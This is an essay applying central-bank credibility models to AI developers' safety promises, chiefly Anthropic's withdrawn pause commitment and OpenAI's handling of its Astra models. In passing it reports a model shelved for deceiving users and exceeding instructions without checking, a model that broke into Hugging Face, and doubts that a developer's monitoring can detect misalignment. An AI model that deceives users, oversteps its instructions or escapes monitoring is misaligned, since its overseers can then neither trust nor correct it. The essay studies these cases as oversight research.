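The higher levels were also undefined. RAND describes its top level of security as "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to be sure of complying, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy. It also came to see fixed lists of controls for future models as too rigid, and now prefers to ask for a convincing argument that a model is safe.

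Karnofsky, who by then worked for the company, went further and argued that a unilateral promise to pause had never been a good idea. In 2023 he had wanted policies like this one to make companies work harder on safeguards and to give regulators practices they could copy. He thought neither aim needed an unbreakable promise, and he wished the first version had not given such a strong impression of being unbreakable.

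He thought targets work when they are ambitious but achievable. The ASL-3 safeguards had required cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and he credited the old policy with securing it. But at the higher levels, he saw no way for Anthropic to protect its models against state attackers in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. He reported that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years.

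Karnofsky doubted that a pause would even serve as a warning. He expected that if Anthropic paused alone in the political climate of early 2026, it would look deluded and its rivals would find it easier to recruit and raise money. He accepted that pausing alone could be right in some future situation, but did not trust himself to define that situation in advance.

His best argument, to my mind the hardest for critics to answer, is about honesty.

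If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold means stopping for years, everyone in the company has a reason to find that it hasn't. Schaumburg and Tambalotti's central bank doesn't face this problem, because everyone in their model sees the cost shock. Anthropic measures its own models, so a harsher promise gives it more reason to find that they haven't crossed the threshold. In November 2026, Anthropic declared a threshold met after doing so no longer obliged it to stop, which fits Karnofsky's argument.

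### What the critics said

Many critics objected more to the broken assurance than to the new policy. One recalled Anthropic employees saying, more than a dozen times, that the policy bound the company in advance and that outsiders should hold it to account. Others had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then promise that had made the policy worth supporting. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

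One defender of the first policy pointed out that its text had been very clear about when Anthropic would pause, and that changing the text was a separate matter. Critics answered that a pause depended on an unwritten condition, whether Anthropic's leaders still thought it was a good idea when the time came, because if they didn't, they would rewrite the policy. Both sides have a point, since a promise can be clear about when it applies and still be unlikely to last until then.

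Some also disputed that careless companies were holding back a careful one. They asked in what sense a developer is still careful if it speeds up whenever a careless one does. Anthropic could reply that it would still have better safeguards than the others, which may be true but is a much weaker claim than the one it made in 2023.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but ended up cautiously in favour. As they see it, Anthropic had three options: retain the promise and pause, retain it and use the exit, or drop it openly and offer something else. They preferred the third because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company would not follow. They had already considered a pause unlikely.

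They thought the change had drawbacks. It makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and a report of high risk will alarm people less than a pause would. Other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Williams and Freund suggested some firm promises that Anthropic could realistically have made, such as a minimum staffing level for work on the Roadmap, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

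They may have been too quick to dismiss the exit. They object that Anthropic would have been tempted to argue that its own models added little to the danger, but it can make the same argument in a Risk Report and is still tempted to. Using the exit would at least have been a definite event, tied to a particular rival and threshold, and outsiders could have asked whether the condition was met.

### A promise dropped before it fell due

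Random re-optimisation is the worst fit. In Schaumburg and Tambalotti's model, the plan is no more likely to fail when it is hard to keep, whereas Anthropic's own reasons for the rewrite are largely about how hard the promise was becoming to keep. The model does fit in one respect, because in it a new policymaker drops the old plan once it has shaped expectations. By 2026, Anthropic could likewise drop its promise without undoing its ASL-3 safeguards, the frameworks OpenAI and Google had published, or the requirements for such frameworks that California, New York and the European Union had begun to impose.

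Anthropic also did not invoke the exit clause it had written for careless rivals when it rewrote the commitment. By its own account, the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It may have had good reasons to abandon the promise, but people who rely on a promise can plan only for the exits they know about in advance.

Anthropic's pause commitment most closely resembles a promise that its maker drops as it becomes burdensome, except that Anthropic acted before it had to bear the burden. Anthropic says it restructured the policy before its models reached the higher levels. Less than nine months later, it found that it had met a threshold derived from one of those levels. Under the old promise, a similar finding would have required either a pause or safeguards that Karnofsky thought nobody could build in time.

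Replacing the commitment early and openly was better than quietly breaching it, and it gave people some warning. It also meant that nobody saw Anthropic refuse to pause when its policy required it, but a company can have a perfect record of keeping its promises if it always revises them before it has to act on them.

Internal documents showing when work on the rewrite began could change this verdict. It would be supported if the work began when staff first estimated the cost of ASL-4 security, but if it began when the biological tests proved uninformative, Anthropic could more plausibly claim that it was correcting a badly designed promise. Karnofsky's account includes both motives, and he says he wanted the change sooner.

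The direction of later revisions is informative too. A company that was simply learning would sometimes make a promise stricter just as it was about to apply. In May 2025 and February 2026 Anthropic did the reverse. Its clearest tightenings since then, on reviewers and redactions, concern procedure and probably cost it little. (It did delay some training in November 2026, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported, but a voluntary delay says little about whether it would keep a promise it regretted.)

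If careless rivals were the real obstacle, Anthropic should also welcome rules that slow everyone down, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would limit how fast AI can improve itself, and hopes to formalise the company's voluntary steps towards it. This is consistent with a collective action problem. Yet he also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits, which would be a reason against a pause even if every company agreed to it. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

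The clearest test would come if Anthropic were well ahead of its competitors with a highly capable model and had no strong argument that the model was safe. Its policy would then require it to wait, and it could not cite competition as a reason to proceed. It would have to accept the delay or revise the policy again.

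## Estimating how likely a promise is to be kept

In Schaumburg and Tambalotti's model, firms know q, the probability that a promise is kept. In practice, people have to estimate it from the policymaker's record. Economists have nearly half a century of data on the Federal Reserve, enough for a fairly precise estimate if one trusts the model. An AI developer has a few years of history and perhaps two or three real tests, which are consistent with almost any value of q.

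### The Federal Reserve, 1966 to 2012

*How Credible Is the Federal Reserve?* (Debortoli and Lakdawala, 2016) estimates q with a version of the Smets-Wouters model. Each quarter, the central bank either keeps its old plan or makes a new one, with fixed odds, as in Schaumburg and Tambalotti's model.

Nobody can directly observe whether the bank has dropped its plan, but economic data provide evidence. While a plan lasts, interest rates, output and inflation still reflect promises the bank made after earlier shocks. When the bank drops the plan, those promises no longer affect them, and the economy depends less on its own past. For each quarter, Debortoli and Lakdawala compared how well the data fit a continued plan and a dropped one, and estimated the probability of each. Since a burst of large shocks could look like a change of plan, their model also allowed for switches between calm and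 turbulent periods.

They used seven quarterly series from the start of 1966 to mid-2012: growth in output, consumption, investment and wages, plus hours worked, inflation and the federal funds rate (the short-term interest rate the Fed steers). Before looking at the data, they treated every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

The most likely value of q, the probability that a plan survives from one quarter to the next, is 0.81, with a 90 percent range from 0.78 to 0.85. At 0.81, a plan lasts a little over five quarters on average and has about a 43 percent chance of surviving a year. Starting the data in 1979, when Volcker took over, gives the same figure, so the estimate doesn't support the common view that the Fed became much more reliable from then on. A different assumption about shocks to firms' profit margins lowers q to 0.73, which is below the 90 percent range, so the range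 leaves out some of the uncertainty about the model itself.

Debortoli and Lakdawala found five quarters in which the Fed more likely than not dropped its plan, and two more in which the probability that it did so was above 40 percent.

| Quarter | Event they connect with it | Policy compared with the old plan |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1969 | Arthur Burns becomes chairman in early 1970 | Looser |
| Early 1979 (weaker evidence) | Volcker becomes chairman in mid-1979 | Looser |
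| Third quarter of 1980 | Volcker's fight against inflation becomes credible | Looser |
| Late 1984 | The Fed may have ended an experiment with targeting bank reserves | Looser |
| Third quarter of 1989 | A turn in policy that other economists date to December 1988 | Looser |
| Early 1993 (weaker evidence) | The Fed starts announcing its interest-rate target in February 1994 | Tighter |
| Late 2008 | Financial crisis, with interest rates near zero | Tighter |

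Some of these matches are inexact. The model puts the 1979 change before Volcker arrived and the 1993 change a year before the announcement. The two changes linked to Volcker also count as looser policy, which is odd because people remember him for tightening it. The 2008 case may not be a broken promise, because the Fed could hardly cut interest rates any further and the method records the resulting surprise as a change of plan. An AI developer that fails to build its safeguards in time would raise a similar question about whether it was unwilling or unable.

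Most of the supposed changes of plan can't be dated. With q at 0.81, the Fed should have dropped about 35 plans in those 186 quarters. But in calm times the economy looks almost the same whether or not the bank keeps its plan, so the estimated probability of a change stays near 20 percent. The estimate of q can still be precise because q also affects what firms expect, and through that how prices and interest rates respond to every shock. That precision therefore depends on the model being right about expectations.

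### How full commitment and discretion compare

Debortoli and Lakdawala also estimated the two extremes, full commitment and discretion, separately. They scored each version by its log marginal likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts the data (higher is better). Partial commitment scored −1,020 and discretion −1,128, a very large gap. They could not get a reliable score for full commitment, but its best fit was much worse than that of the other two.

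From the mid-1970s to the early 1980s, inflation was closer to the model's prediction under discretion. After that, it matched the prediction under full commitment almost perfectly. Interest rates in the early 1980s were persistently higher than either prediction, which is consistent with people only half believing the central bank's plan to lower inflation.

The comparison is less decisive against the original Smets-Wouters model, in which the bank sets interest rates by a fixed formula and has no plan to keep or drop. On data from before the financial crisis, this model scored −880 and partial commitment −874, a difference that Debortoli and Lakdawala considered small. They also mention a similar study by Chen, Kirsanova and Leith, who used a simpler model, let the bank's priorities change over time and found that discretion fitted better.

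It is also hard to call 0.81 a record of kept promises, because the Fed never published the plans being tested. Debortoli and Lakdawala inferred what an optimising bank would have promised after each shock, then asked whether the Fed seemed to do it. An AI developer's promises are in writing, but there is hardly any data on whether developers keep them.

By their measure, an 81 percent chance of keeping a plan brings only about a tenth of the gain from moving from discretion to full commitment, far less than a similar chance brings in Schaumburg and Tambalotti's small model.

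### One withdrawal in 9.7 quarters

Making the same estimate for Anthropic requires deciding what counts as dropping the plan. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between 19 September 2023 and 8 July 2026, which makes eight revisions, or about one every four months. If each revision counted as a dropped plan, q would be about 0.49 a quarter. But most revisions did not change the central promise, and Anthropic withdrew the pause commitment only once, on 24 February 2026, after about 9.7 quarters.

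One withdrawal in 9.7 quarters gives

withdrawal rate = 1/9.7 ≈ 0.103 per quarter

q = e^(−0.103) ≈ 0.90

To see how far wrong this could be, assume that the rate is constant and let m be the number of withdrawals one would expect in 9.7 quarters. A 95 percent range leaves out rates so low that even one withdrawal would be a surprise, and rates so high that it would be a surprise to see no more than one. The limits are where each surprise has a probability of 2.5 percent:

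1 − e^(−m) = 0.025, so m ≈ 0.025 and the rate is about 0.3% per quarter

e^(−m)(1 + m) = 0.025, so m ≈ 5.57 and the rate is about 57% per quarter

| | Lowest rate | Central estimate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawals per quarter | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Keeping probability (q) | 0.997 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Average life of the promise | 96 years | 2.4 years | 5 months |
| Chance of surviving a year | 99% | 66% | 10% |

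(A rate of 57 percent means a 44 percent chance of at least one withdrawal in a quarter, because the formula allows for more than one.)

The range includes both a promise that would outlast everyone who wrote it and one that would probably be withdrawn by the next product launch. A slightly better method treats the 9.7 quarters as a waiting time, because Anthropic could withdraw this promise only once. This lowers the upper limit from 57 to 38 percent and leaves the lower limit unchanged.

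Debortoli and Lakdawala's starting assumption that every value of q is equally likely, combined with nine quarters of keeping the promise and one of dropping it, gives an average estimate of 0.83. This is very close to the estimate for the Fed, but only by coincidence. The 90 percent range runs from 0.64 to 0.97, more than four times as wide as theirs.

If withdrawals continued at the same rate, it would take about 49 years and twenty withdrawals to narrow the range to between 6 and 16 percent. Adding data from other developers would be quicker, but their promises differ in firmness and they react to one another, so they are not independent draws from the same distribution. Studying Anthropic because it withdrew its promise also pushes the estimated rate up, because the case was certain to include a withdrawal.

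### Reliable overall, unreliable when needed

A bigger problem is that the calculation treats all quarters alike. A promise binds when keeping it means doing something the developer would rather not do, such as holding back a finished model. In late 2023, Anthropic's pause commitment required the company to prepare but not to pause. Its conduct in a quarter like that is weak evidence of what it would do with a dangerous model ready to launch.

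Suppose a promise binds in 5 percent of quarters and the developer breaks it in 80 percent of those. It then breaks the promise in only 4 percent of all quarters (0.05 × 0.80), so it looks 96 percent reliable. But when someone actually needs the promise, it fails four times in five. Very different developers can have the same overall figure:

| Quarters in which the promise binds | Chance of breaking it when it binds | Overall reliability | Reliability when it binds |
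|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 96% | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 96% | 80% |
| 40% | 10% | 96% | 90% |

The developer in the first row has a 66 percent chance of going ten quarters without breaking its promise. Ten clean quarters therefore raise the odds that an outsider is dealing with a developer that always keeps its word, rather than this one, by a factor of only 1.5. Seeing the developer keep the promise once when it binds raises those odds by a factor of five. The outsider would need about 39 clean quarters, nearly ten years, to learn as much from the overall record.

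Debortoli and Lakdawala considered a version of this problem. Their method assumes that the Fed drops its plans at random, so they tested whether recent economic conditions helped to predict when it did so. If there were no real connection, chance would produce one at least as strong as they found about one time in ten. They concluded that their assumption was reasonable, but the test supports it fairly weakly, because the estimated probability that the Fed dropped its plan mostly stays at 20 percent, leaving few clear cases to test. Still, the Fed constantly faces new shocks and has a burdensome plan to keep in many quarters. Anthropic's 9.7 quarters include at most one or two in which the pause commitment could have constrained the company, so the estimate of 0.90 mainly describes quarters in which the commitment was easy to keep.

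### When a safety standard did bind

Few public cases come close to testing whether a promise will be kept. Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 in May 2025 is an unclear case because the company had just narrowed the security standard.

OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 is a clearer case. The company slowed the model's release because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). This may have been the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Only days earlier, OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Both companies were preparing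 to sell shares to the public.

The delay was short, though. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run it had been holding back, and on 1 September it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. It released the model two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI had already judged the safeguards sufficient for release by the time it formally called Astra Critical, so the halt its framework requires at that level had no practical effect.

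OpenAI was in one way more careful than this suggests, because it started restricting Astra on suspicion, more than three weeks before it was sure. It is hard to know how much the written promise mattered, because the two-week training pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which might have led even a company with no framework to pause. The episode is decent evidence that OpenAI will accept a few weeks of delay and considerable expense, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI would accept a year's delay.

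A month later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra at all. The model was due in October and, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), users had expected it in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's coding tool. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company withheld the model because it had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

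This is the best example so far of a developer giving up a planned release because of a safety standard. But OpenAI probably lost less than it would have by withholding its first Astra model, which was already on sale. A model that deceives its users and exceeds their instructions is also a worse product, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons not to release it. A promise to pause would be harder to keep if the model were obedient and popular but could also help someone build a weapon.

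OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Companies may have quietly withheld other models, in which case the public record makes them look less reliable than they are. They may also have quietly released models that fell short, and outsiders would be even less likely to hear about those.

Even if all three cases count as kept promises, which is generous, they are weak evidence of reliability. A developer that kept its word only 37 percent of the time when it mattered would still keep three out of three promises about one time in twenty. The cases also involve two companies and different kinds of standards, and none required a pause of many months.

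### What studies of compliance measure

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises that the first of these companies had made in July 2023. The promises included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting on safety. The researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no items and gave a company a point for an item only if the company itself had published enough evidence by the end of 2024.

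The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple signed only in July 2024 and so had about five months to produce evidence. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 of the companies scored zero on it.

The 53 percent figure is not an average q. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, and they acknowledge that a company could be keeping a promise without publishing any. This is most likely for security, because a company has good reasons not to reveal its defences to thieves. Some of the 11 also do little model development, so the promise hardly applied to them. On the other hand, a company could earn points for things it would have done anyway. The promises also had no tripwires, so the scores do not show how a company behaves when keeping a promise requires it to stop.

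In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks that 12 companies published after the Seoul summit against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18 percent, and a company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54 percent. These scores measure what companies promised, not whether they kept their promises. But Stelling and colleagues found many commitments too vague for anyone to determine whether a company had kept them. More data would not help to estimate q for such a promise, because nobody could say which events counted as breaking it.

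The count of Anthropic's revisions has a related weakness because it relies on the company's own list of changes and would miss any left off that list. *Silent Revision* (2026) studies changes to safety frameworks that developers do not disclose.

### A trigger that the developer measures

These estimates all assume that someone can tell when a promise applies. This is fairly easy with the Fed's promises, because statistical agencies publish figures for output, wages and prices, and anyone can check whether inflation has gone up. Under Anthropic's policy, by contrast, the threshold for automating AI research is met "if we determine" that its models satisfy certain conditions, so Anthropic decides when its own promise applies.

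This can make a record look better than it is without anyone breaking a declared promise. Suppose a developer's models cross a threshold ten times, but the developer recognises only five of the crossings and applies the promised safeguards after each of those. Outsiders see five promises kept out of five, although the developer applied the safeguards only half the time they were due. Outsiders often cannot correct for the other five crossings, because the developer's tests are the only evidence of them.

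This can happen without anyone being dishonest. OpenAI underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face, and tests of dangerous abilities often give unclear results. But the incentive Karnofsky described will probably bias the errors towards finding that a model has not crossed the threshold. The same problem affects judgements about safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of prohibited requests in its tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI built the safeguards, ran the tests and decided the result was good enough.

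The burden of proof makes some difference. If a developer has to act whenever it cannot rule out a dangerous ability, as OpenAI did with Astra in August, an unclear test result leads to more caution. If it has to act only after determining that the ability exists, the same result lets it carry on.

Outside checks would help more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for auditors with secure access to companies' private information, and says that "grading their own homework" has a poor record in many industries. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that four outside organisations would begin evaluating its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Their evaluations could show whether the safeguards work, but would not necessarily settle whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

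Another approach is to rely less on thresholds. In September OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. A firm rule of this kind would apply to every such run, whether or not anyone had declared a model dangerous. Outsiders who could see the documents would have many chances to check whether the company followed its own rule, including times when it was in a hurry.

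## What makes a promise costly to break

In Schaumburg and Tambalotti's model, a central bank keeps its plan with probability q but has no incentive to, because it always gains by dropping the plan once the cost shock has passed. Real central banks keep some inconvenient promises, and economists have several explanations. A bank may fear that nobody will believe it next time. A government may have given the decision to people who cannot change their instructions. Or the bank may accept a painful recession now to make its later promises more believable. AI developers have rough counterparts to all of these, and since January 2026 California has also required the largest ones to follow their own safety frameworks.

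### Losing the next promise

Sunakawa and Nakata (2018), in *Credible Forward Guidance*, studied a promise that a central bank can make in a deep recession, when it has already cut its interest rate as far as it can. The bank promises to keep the rate that low after the recession ends, which will cause a temporary boom. People who expect the boom spend more and charge more straight away, which makes the recession milder. Once the recession is over, however, the bank no longer wants the boom and is tempted to raise rates early.

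In the model, a bank that breaks its promise loses its reputation for a number of quarters. If another crisis comes during that time, nobody believes its promises and the recession is much deeper. The bank weighs that risk against the nuisance of the boom. Sunakawa and Nakata looked for the best plan that the bank would never want to break.

They assumed a 0.5 percent chance each quarter that a crisis begins, because the United States had two such crises in roughly the first hundred years of the Federal Reserve. The table gives their estimates of the harm done by the floor on interest rates. The chance of a new crisis and the share of the gain are calculated from their figures.

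| How long the bank's reputation stays lost | Chance that a new crisis begins in that time | Welfare cost | Share of the gain from full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| For good | Certain eventually | 29.5 | 100% |
| 25 years | 39% | 31.0 | 98% |
| 15 years | 26% | 34.6 | 95% |
| 5 years | 10% | 63.3 | 66% |
| No time at all (discretion) | 0% | 128.1 | 0% |

Even a five-year punishment secures about two thirds of the gain, although the bank will probably not need its reputation in those five years. The bank's losses rise with the square of the boom, so a small boom causes only a small loss, and a weak threat is enough to make the bank keep a small promise.

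A bank whose reputation recovers in five years makes only small promises, and it always keeps them. It promises to hold rates at the floor for two extra quarters after a crisis, whether the crisis lasted one quarter or eight. Under full commitment, it would hold them there for two extra quarters after the one-quarter crisis and six after the eight-quarter crisis. Under quasi-commitment, by contrast, a bank with little credibility still makes an ambitious promise and often breaks it.

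The two approaches can still give similar results. Sunakawa and Nakata cite a study in which quasi-commitment, with a suitable q, came reasonably close to the outcome of a reputation model. Their paper is a preliminary draft, and the main version of its model leaves out firms' expectations of future inflation. When they put those expectations back, they could solve the model only if a lost reputation took about 19 years or more to recover, so the results for recovery times of five and 15 years are less secure than the others.

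### Choosing when to break a promise

Canetg (2021), in *Strategic deviations in optimal monetary policy*, objects to the constant q because a bank that drops its plan at random will sometimes do so when it would be better off keeping it. In Canetg's model, the bank decides each time whether to keep its promise. If it breaks the promise, it loses its credibility and has a 10 percent chance of recovering it each quarter, or a 97 percent chance within eight years.

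In the last of the model's four periods, everyone knows that the bank will do as it likes, so no one believes a promise about that period. The bank then has no credibility to protect in the third period, so it breaks its promise there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period. Canetg concludes that a constant 50% chance of keeping a promise cannot describe a bank that decides for itself whether to keep it.

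This depends on everybody knowing when the game ends. If enough people mistakenly believe that the promise may outlast its true end date, the bank still has something to lose by breaking it. After three cost shocks that all raise prices, the bank keeps its promise as long as people give the promise at least a 53 percent chance of continuing. If the third shock lowers prices instead, the threshold rises to 82 percent, because the bank has already promised falling prices by then, and the shock makes the fall larger and the promise more painful to keep.

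If people's belief lies between those two figures, the bank keeps its promise after one kind of shock and breaks it after the other. The two shocks are equally likely, so before either occurs, people think the bank has an even chance of keeping its promise. Canetg mentions this case only in a footnote, but it somewhat weakens the objection because it shows that partial credibility can result from choice. The assumption that the odds are the same in every situation is still wrong, because the bank breaks its promise when keeping it would hurt most. An AI developer might do the same with a promise to pause.

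For AI developers, both models suggest that reputation works best for promises that come up often. Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and if it stopped, people would quickly trust it less on the next one. A pause of a year or more may come up only once. A developer that thinks the next model will decide the race is close to Canetg's last period, with little time left to use a good reputation.

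Anthropic replaced its pause commitment with goals that it expects to reach. This also looks a little like the approach of Sunakawa and Nakata's bank, which promises only what its reputation can support, although their bank never makes a larger promise first.

### Who can change the instructions

A government can also hand monetary policy to an independent central bank, with a goal set by law and governors it cannot easily dismiss. The bank chooses how to pursue the goal but cannot change the law. Schaumburg and Tambalotti relate their measure of credibility to Cukierman's measure of a central bank's independence in practice, which is how often its governors change. They cite a cross-country comparison in which turnover was correlated with the level and variability of inflation. The direction of causation is unclear, since a government with high inflation may well dismiss its governor.

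Central bank governors probably change too rarely for turnover to explain most broken promises. Sunakawa and Nakata report that governors last about five years on average at the Bank of Japan and about ten at the Bank of Canada. If promises failed only when a governor left, q, the probability that a promise survives a quarter, would be 0.95 to 0.975. Debortoli and Lakdawala's estimate for the Federal Reserve was 0.81, which implies that its plans last, on average, much less than a chairman's four-year term. If their model is right, chairmen drop many of their own plans.

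The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the closest thing Anthropic has to an independent guardian, but it has limited say over the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the current text, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board then approves them "in consultation with" the Trust, so it must hear the Trust but does not need its agreement. Anthropic must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it could give no advance notice.

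The Trust has firmer powers over outside reviewers and over Risk Reports that rely heavily on comparisons with rivals. But those powers come from the policy, and under the policy's own terms the board could remove them after consulting the Trust. The Trust's main protection is that it helps choose the board, which gives it a slow, indirect way to resist such changes.

In ordinary cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether to proceed, and then inform the board and the Trust. The officer also interprets the policy when its meaning is in doubt. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the reviewer does not assess whether the company's decisions were sound. Central bankers also interpret their own mandate, sometimes generously, but they need a legislature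 to change it.

### Volcker's recession as an investment

Schaumburg and Tambalotti suggest that Volcker accepted a deep recession to gain credibility, which would have given him another reason to keep a promise that was painful to keep. They add that he may have chosen a good moment, because a bank with little credibility needs a much sharper recession to keep inflation near its best path if a cost shock is going to last. If people expected the first oil shock of the 1970s to persist and the second to be temporary, Volcker, who faced the second, needed a milder recession than the first would have required. The Fed had tried to tighten policy in 1975, after the first shock, but soon gave up. Schaumburg and Tambalotti admit that this explanation stretches their model somewhat.

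One quarter after the shock in the earlier cost-shock example, the bank with a q of one half would add about 0.23 to its loss by carrying out the rest of its plan, and nothing by dropping it. If carrying out the plan persuaded firms that q is really 5/6, the bank's loss from each later shock of the same size would be 0.68 instead of 0.75, so it would take a little over three more shocks to make up for the added loss. If the bank somehow won complete credibility, two would almost be enough.

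A central bank can count on more shocks. But it is uncertain how much Volcker's investment gained, since Debortoli and Lakdawala's estimate of q did not rise when they started their data with his arrival. (Each of their estimates does assume that q stayed constant throughout.)

An AI developer makes a similar investment when it gives up revenue to keep a promise. The nearest examples are OpenAI's delay of Astra and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, though both cost the company fairly little. A company trying to build credibility would presumably also have announced the second decision before a newspaper reported it.

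### Evaluators who can publish

Breaking a promise damages a reputation only if people find out. Anyone can look up the inflation rate, but most of what happens inside an AI company is hidden, so a developer that wants people to trust it needs to let outsiders check whether it keeps its promises.

In *An update on independent evaluators*, dated 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six people from METR now had access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

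OpenAI followed in November by reaching agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations can publish independently too, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Even a short delay could matter, because OpenAI released Astra two days after formally designating it Critical. An unfavourable report a month later could damage the company's reputation but could not affect the launch.

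METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, is an example of what such access can produce. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting on goals of their own was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

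METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good reason to give evaluators both access and the right to publish, since either alone would have left the public too optimistic about the monitoring. METR's reasoning also implies that the risk may not stay low as models improve.

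The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's authority, because examiners are backed by law and METR's staff have access only with Anthropic's agreement. METR's staff can make a broken promise embarrassing, provided that the company keeps giving them access.

### Laws that bind a developer to its own document

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). A large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own safety framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework has to cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a dangerous model that took less computing to train could fall outside it.

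The framework must describe how the developer sets its thresholds, which safeguards follow and what would lead it to update the document. The law does not specify how strict the thresholds or safeguards must be or require anyone to pause. If the developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It does not need approval, and the law sets no standard for the justification. It is also unclear which version the developer must follow before it publishes the new one.

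The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, depending on severity, which is about 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company covered. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The law does not specify whether a breach that lasts for months counts as one violation or many.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same duty and the same rule on changes. Its maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new state office may add reporting requirements, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

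The European Union's code of practice is voluntary. It gives developers one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial copy of the full text. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission was due to start enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, with powers that include recalling a model. Article 101 of the Act also allows fines.

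| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Signatories promise to |
| What must it do to change the framework? | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | The same | Record how and why it changed, and keep it at least "state-of-the-art" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

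The maximum European fine is at least fifteen times the Californian one for the smallest company that California covers, and the difference grows with the company's size. But the fine is for breaching the Act, and a signatory that departs from the code can still argue that it complied with the Act in some other way.

### A legal form of quasi-commitment

Suppose a developer's framework rules out releasing a certain kind of model until a safeguard is ready, and the developer finishes such a model before the safeguard. In California, the developer can wait, or it can release the model anyway and risk a fine of up to $1 million. It can also rewrite the framework, release the model and publish its reasons within a month. Its lawyers would presumably prefer rewriting the framework to openly breaching it.

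Under SB 53, each version of a developer's framework binds the developer until the next version. This resembles the promise of Schaumburg and Tambalotti's central banker, whose plan holds until a successor replaces it. As in the model, the public learns of the replacement, though under SB 53 this can take up to 30 days. The main difference is that the central banker's plan ends at random, whereas the developer chooses when to rewrite its promise and has most reason to do so when the promise is hardest to keep.

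To see how much such a law can achieve, let r be the chance that a developer rewrites a promise in a given quarter and b the chance that it quietly breaks the current version. The promise survives the quarter with probability

q = (1 − r)(1 − b)

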